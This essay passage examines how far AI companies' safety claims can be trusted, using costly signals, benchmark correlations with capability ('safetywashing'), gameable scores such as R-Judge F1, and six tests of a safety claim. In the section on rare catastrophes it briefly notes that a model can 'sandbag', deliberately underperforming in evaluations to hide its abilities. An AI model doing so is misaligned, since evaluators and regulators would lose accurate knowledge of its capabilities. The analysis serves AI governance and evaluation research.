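| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Years of accounting for how it uses its AI chips |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test its models |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover some of the money through its later conduct | Research into models that people can interpret |

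Imbrie and colleagues say Anthropic incurred an installment cost when it held back its first Claude model until another company had released a similar product. Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor.

Sunk and installment costs show that a company was willing to spend money, but they do not change what it would gain by breaking its promise. A testing facility, for example, costs the same whether the company acts on the results or ignores them. Tied hands and reducible costs can give the company a continuing reason to behave well.

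In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that a government could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke a promise to other countries. An AI company could do the same. Suppose it deposits $500 million and gets the money back after three years if it has tested every model before release. If skipping the tests would save it $200 million, the deposit makes testing the more profitable choice as long as the chance of being caught skipping them is above 40%.

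Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find such signals in international politics. For three of the four kinds, a low-cost signal was no more convincing than a free one, and only a high-cost signal increased credibility. The exception was reducible costs, where even a small cost increased credibility. The experiments measured what people believed, which may differ from what the signals justified believing.

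### When a better safety score means a more capable model

Companies also support their safety claims with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether these scores measured anything beyond general ability. To measure general ability, they took 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and used principal component analysis to combine each model's results into one score. This method weights the tests so that the score captures as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%.

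They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* models and no ties, the formula is 1 − 6*D*/(*n*³ − *n*), where *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. For example, if four models rank W, X, Y, Z for ability and W, X, Z, Y for safety, *D* is 2 and the correlation is 0.8.

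Several well-known safety benchmarks had correlations about that high, including 0.82 for a test of everyday moral judgement and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The tests of general ability correlated with one another at only 0.68 on average. A company could therefore raise such safety scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety.

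Not every benchmark followed this pattern. More capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear (correlation of −0.67). Some bias tests had little connection with capability.

If the correlation is high, a good score is weak evidence of any special effort on safety. The benchmark may still be useful, since a model that knows more medicine may give fewer dangerous answers. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a benchmark is good, because a test that measured nothing would also have one.

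The 2024 models are now old, but the problem has persisted. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) attempted to measure honesty separately from accuracy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that larger open models were usually more accurate but not consistently more honest. Yet in *DeepSight* (2026), larger open models averaged 0.47 on MASK and smaller ones 0.40, and the gap between the full and lightweight versions of closed models was wider. A benchmark that scores honesty separately from accuracy can therefore still favour larger models.

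*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. The accuracy score from BBQ, a bias benchmark, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. That score is often the only bias result companies report for a new commercial model.

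A model can also get a good safety score without exercising any judgement. In the R-Judge benchmark, models label 571 records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives it an F1 of 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that this program outscored five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

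Wang and colleagues also ran 18 models on three safety benchmarks for agents. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. An agent can do well on AgentHarm by refusing the task or by being unable to finish it. Safety that comes from inability would disappear as the model improved.

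*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 is far better than GPT-2 at most tasks but could be judged less safe, because GPT-2 could never have helped anyone design a weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring what a malicious person can do with a model's help. Comparing this with what the same person could do alone, as in the laboratory trial with novices that Provos cites, would come closer to measuring external harm than a list of questions does.

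### Six tests of a safety claim

The evidence suggests six tests:

1. Does it reduce external harm? It counts in favour if, for example, attackers can no longer get help with weapons that they could get before. It counts against if companies that did nothing improved just as much, or if the only gain is on a benchmark that rises with general ability.
2. Can outsiders check it? The best sign is that an evaluator whom the company neither chose nor paid repeats the measurement and gets the same result. A bad sign is that the company publishes only its own summary or can replace an evaluator it dislikes.
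3. Does breaking it cost something? Look for a company that broke a similar promise and lost money, customers or permission to sell. If companies have rewritten such promises and carried on as before, the answer is no.
4. Would a careless firm find it expensive? The answer is probably yes if firms with poor safety records refuse to take part, or have to change their practices to do so. It is no if they join and change nothing.
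5. Can rivals use the result? They can if competitors adopt the method and their own models become safer. They can't if it depends on secret data, a patent or a relationship with customers that would take years to build.
6. Does it bind its author as tightly as others? A company that must change its own practices, and pay a similar share of its income, passes. One that already complies while its competitors face large new costs does not.

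I would not add these tests up into a score. An act that fails the last two may still be a moat worth having if it reduces harm, and one that rivals can copy freely may not help anyone.

The table applies the tests to four acts: Anthropic's paper on training Claude with ethical dilemmas, the restricted release of Mythos, the White House commitments and Anthropic's June framework.

| Test | Publishing a training method | Restricting a model's release | Signing a voluntary commitment | Backing a law with a size threshold |
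|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces external harm | Probably, if others use it | Probably, for some months | Unclear | Depends on the rules |
| Outsiders can check it | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Breaking it costs something | Does not apply | Little | Usually little | Yes, once the law passes |
| Expensive for a careless firm | No | Usually | No | Only if the law passes |
| Rivals can use the result | Yes | Not directly | Little to use | Partly |
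| Binds its author as tightly | Does not apply | Yes, and only its author | On paper | Disputed |

### The disputed cells

A published training method can reduce harm and also speed up the race to build stronger models, and human feedback did some of both. The tests on which it looks best are poor evidence of safety, because Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between general ability and MT-Bench, which rates how well a model's answers match human preferences. There is better evidence for the ethical-dilemma training, which reduced specific kinds of misbehaviour. But a careless firm would also publish a method that made its product more attractive, so publication alone is weak evidence that a firm is careful.

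Restricting a release normally costs a company sales, which a careless firm would want to avoid, so a restriction is some evidence that the company cares about safety. The evidence is weaker if the company was short of computing capacity or had no choice. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. That restriction could protect the public as well as a voluntary one would, but it is almost no evidence that OpenAI cares about safety.

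Outsiders can only partly check a lab's reasons for restricting a model. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page report on Mythos Preview when it withheld the model from general release. Most readers could study Anthropic's tests but not run their own. Members of Project Glasswing could run their own tests, but they also benefited from having the model before others.

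The White House commitments score badly mainly because all the companies could sign them without changing much. Breaking a promise sometimes has consequences, but the risk of losing people's trust did not make Anthropic keep its pledge to pause.

Companies can also weaken a voluntary programme before anyone joins it. Under a June 2026 executive order, AI companies were asked to submit models for safety testing 30 days before general release. Chatham House says the period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. A company that takes part deserves some credit, but less if it lobbied for the shorter period.

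People disagree most about the size threshold. Anthropic's framework would give every covered company the same legal duties, but those duties would be a greater burden on a new lab than on Anthropic. This suggests that Anthropic may gain an advantage over rivals, but it isn't evidence of bad faith, because any company that took precautions early would be in the same position, whatever its motives.

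Supporting a law requires little of a company until the law passes. A company can even look careful by backing a strict bill that it expects to fail. Outsiders can read the public proposal, but they may not know what the company asks for in private, as the leaked bill showed.

### Passing the tests cheaply

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. All six tests can be faked to some degree.

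A company can most easily appear to reduce harm by reporting a benchmark score that rises with every larger model. It can pass the outside check by hiring a lenient evaluator, which was also the cheaper choice in Gujarat. It can attach a heavy penalty to a promise with conditions so narrow that the penalty will never apply. A large safety budget may go mostly to making the product follow instructions, which the company would have done anyway.

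A company can appear generous to rivals by publishing a method while withholding the data needed to make it work. It can also support a rule that applies equally to everyone and requires what the company already does.

Some of these tricks are fairly easy to counter. Evaluators can choose the benchmarks after the company has finished training, and report how closely each one tracks general ability. They can also include harmless cases, so that a model can't score well by calling everything unsafe. A regulator can assign the evaluators and have a second team repeat some of their work. It is harder to know what a company would have spent on safety without the publicity, because only the company has the figures, and even the company may not know the answer.

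### Tests that fail for rare catastrophes

The test of external harm fails first, because there may be no harm to count. As with the chemical plants, a careless developer would be almost as likely to have a clean record as a careful one.

Because the record is missing, evaluators have to rely on trials of what people can do with a model. These trials may miss a danger that nobody thought to test for, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that a model can "sandbag", or deliberately do badly in a test to hide what it can do.

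Penalties also work poorly. After a large enough disaster, the company could not pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should. Penalizing the company for breaking its promise, before any disaster happens, would work better, but the penalty has to exceed what the company expects to gain. If skipping a safeguard raised a company's chance of winning a $2 trillion market by five percentage points, its expected gain would be $100 billion. The threat of losing a $10 billion deposit would not stop the company, even if inspectors were certain to find out.

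Patell and Guest describe this problem for a country that might gain overwhelming power from AI. An aggressive government has even more reason than a peaceful one to appear restrained while it waits, so it will accept whatever sunk or installment costs are necessary. The test of whether a careless actor would find the signal costly then fails, because the actor sends it anyway. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change as power grows or new leaders take over. A company's board could also change its mind.

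The other three tests work better because people can apply them before any disaster happens. Outsiders can inspect safeguards, rivals can adopt them and legislators can compare their costs. But inspectors can confirm only that a safeguard is in place, and perhaps nobody knows whether it would be enough.

Patell and Guest's more ambitious suggestion is to make the dangerous act impossible, so that the size of the prize no longer matters. For example, a company might build its systems so that it could not release a model without a digital key held by an outside body. Outsiders would still need to know that the company had no other model hidden. For countries, Patell and Guest think that ruling out a hidden model might require fairly invasive measures, such as tracking large amounts of computing power.
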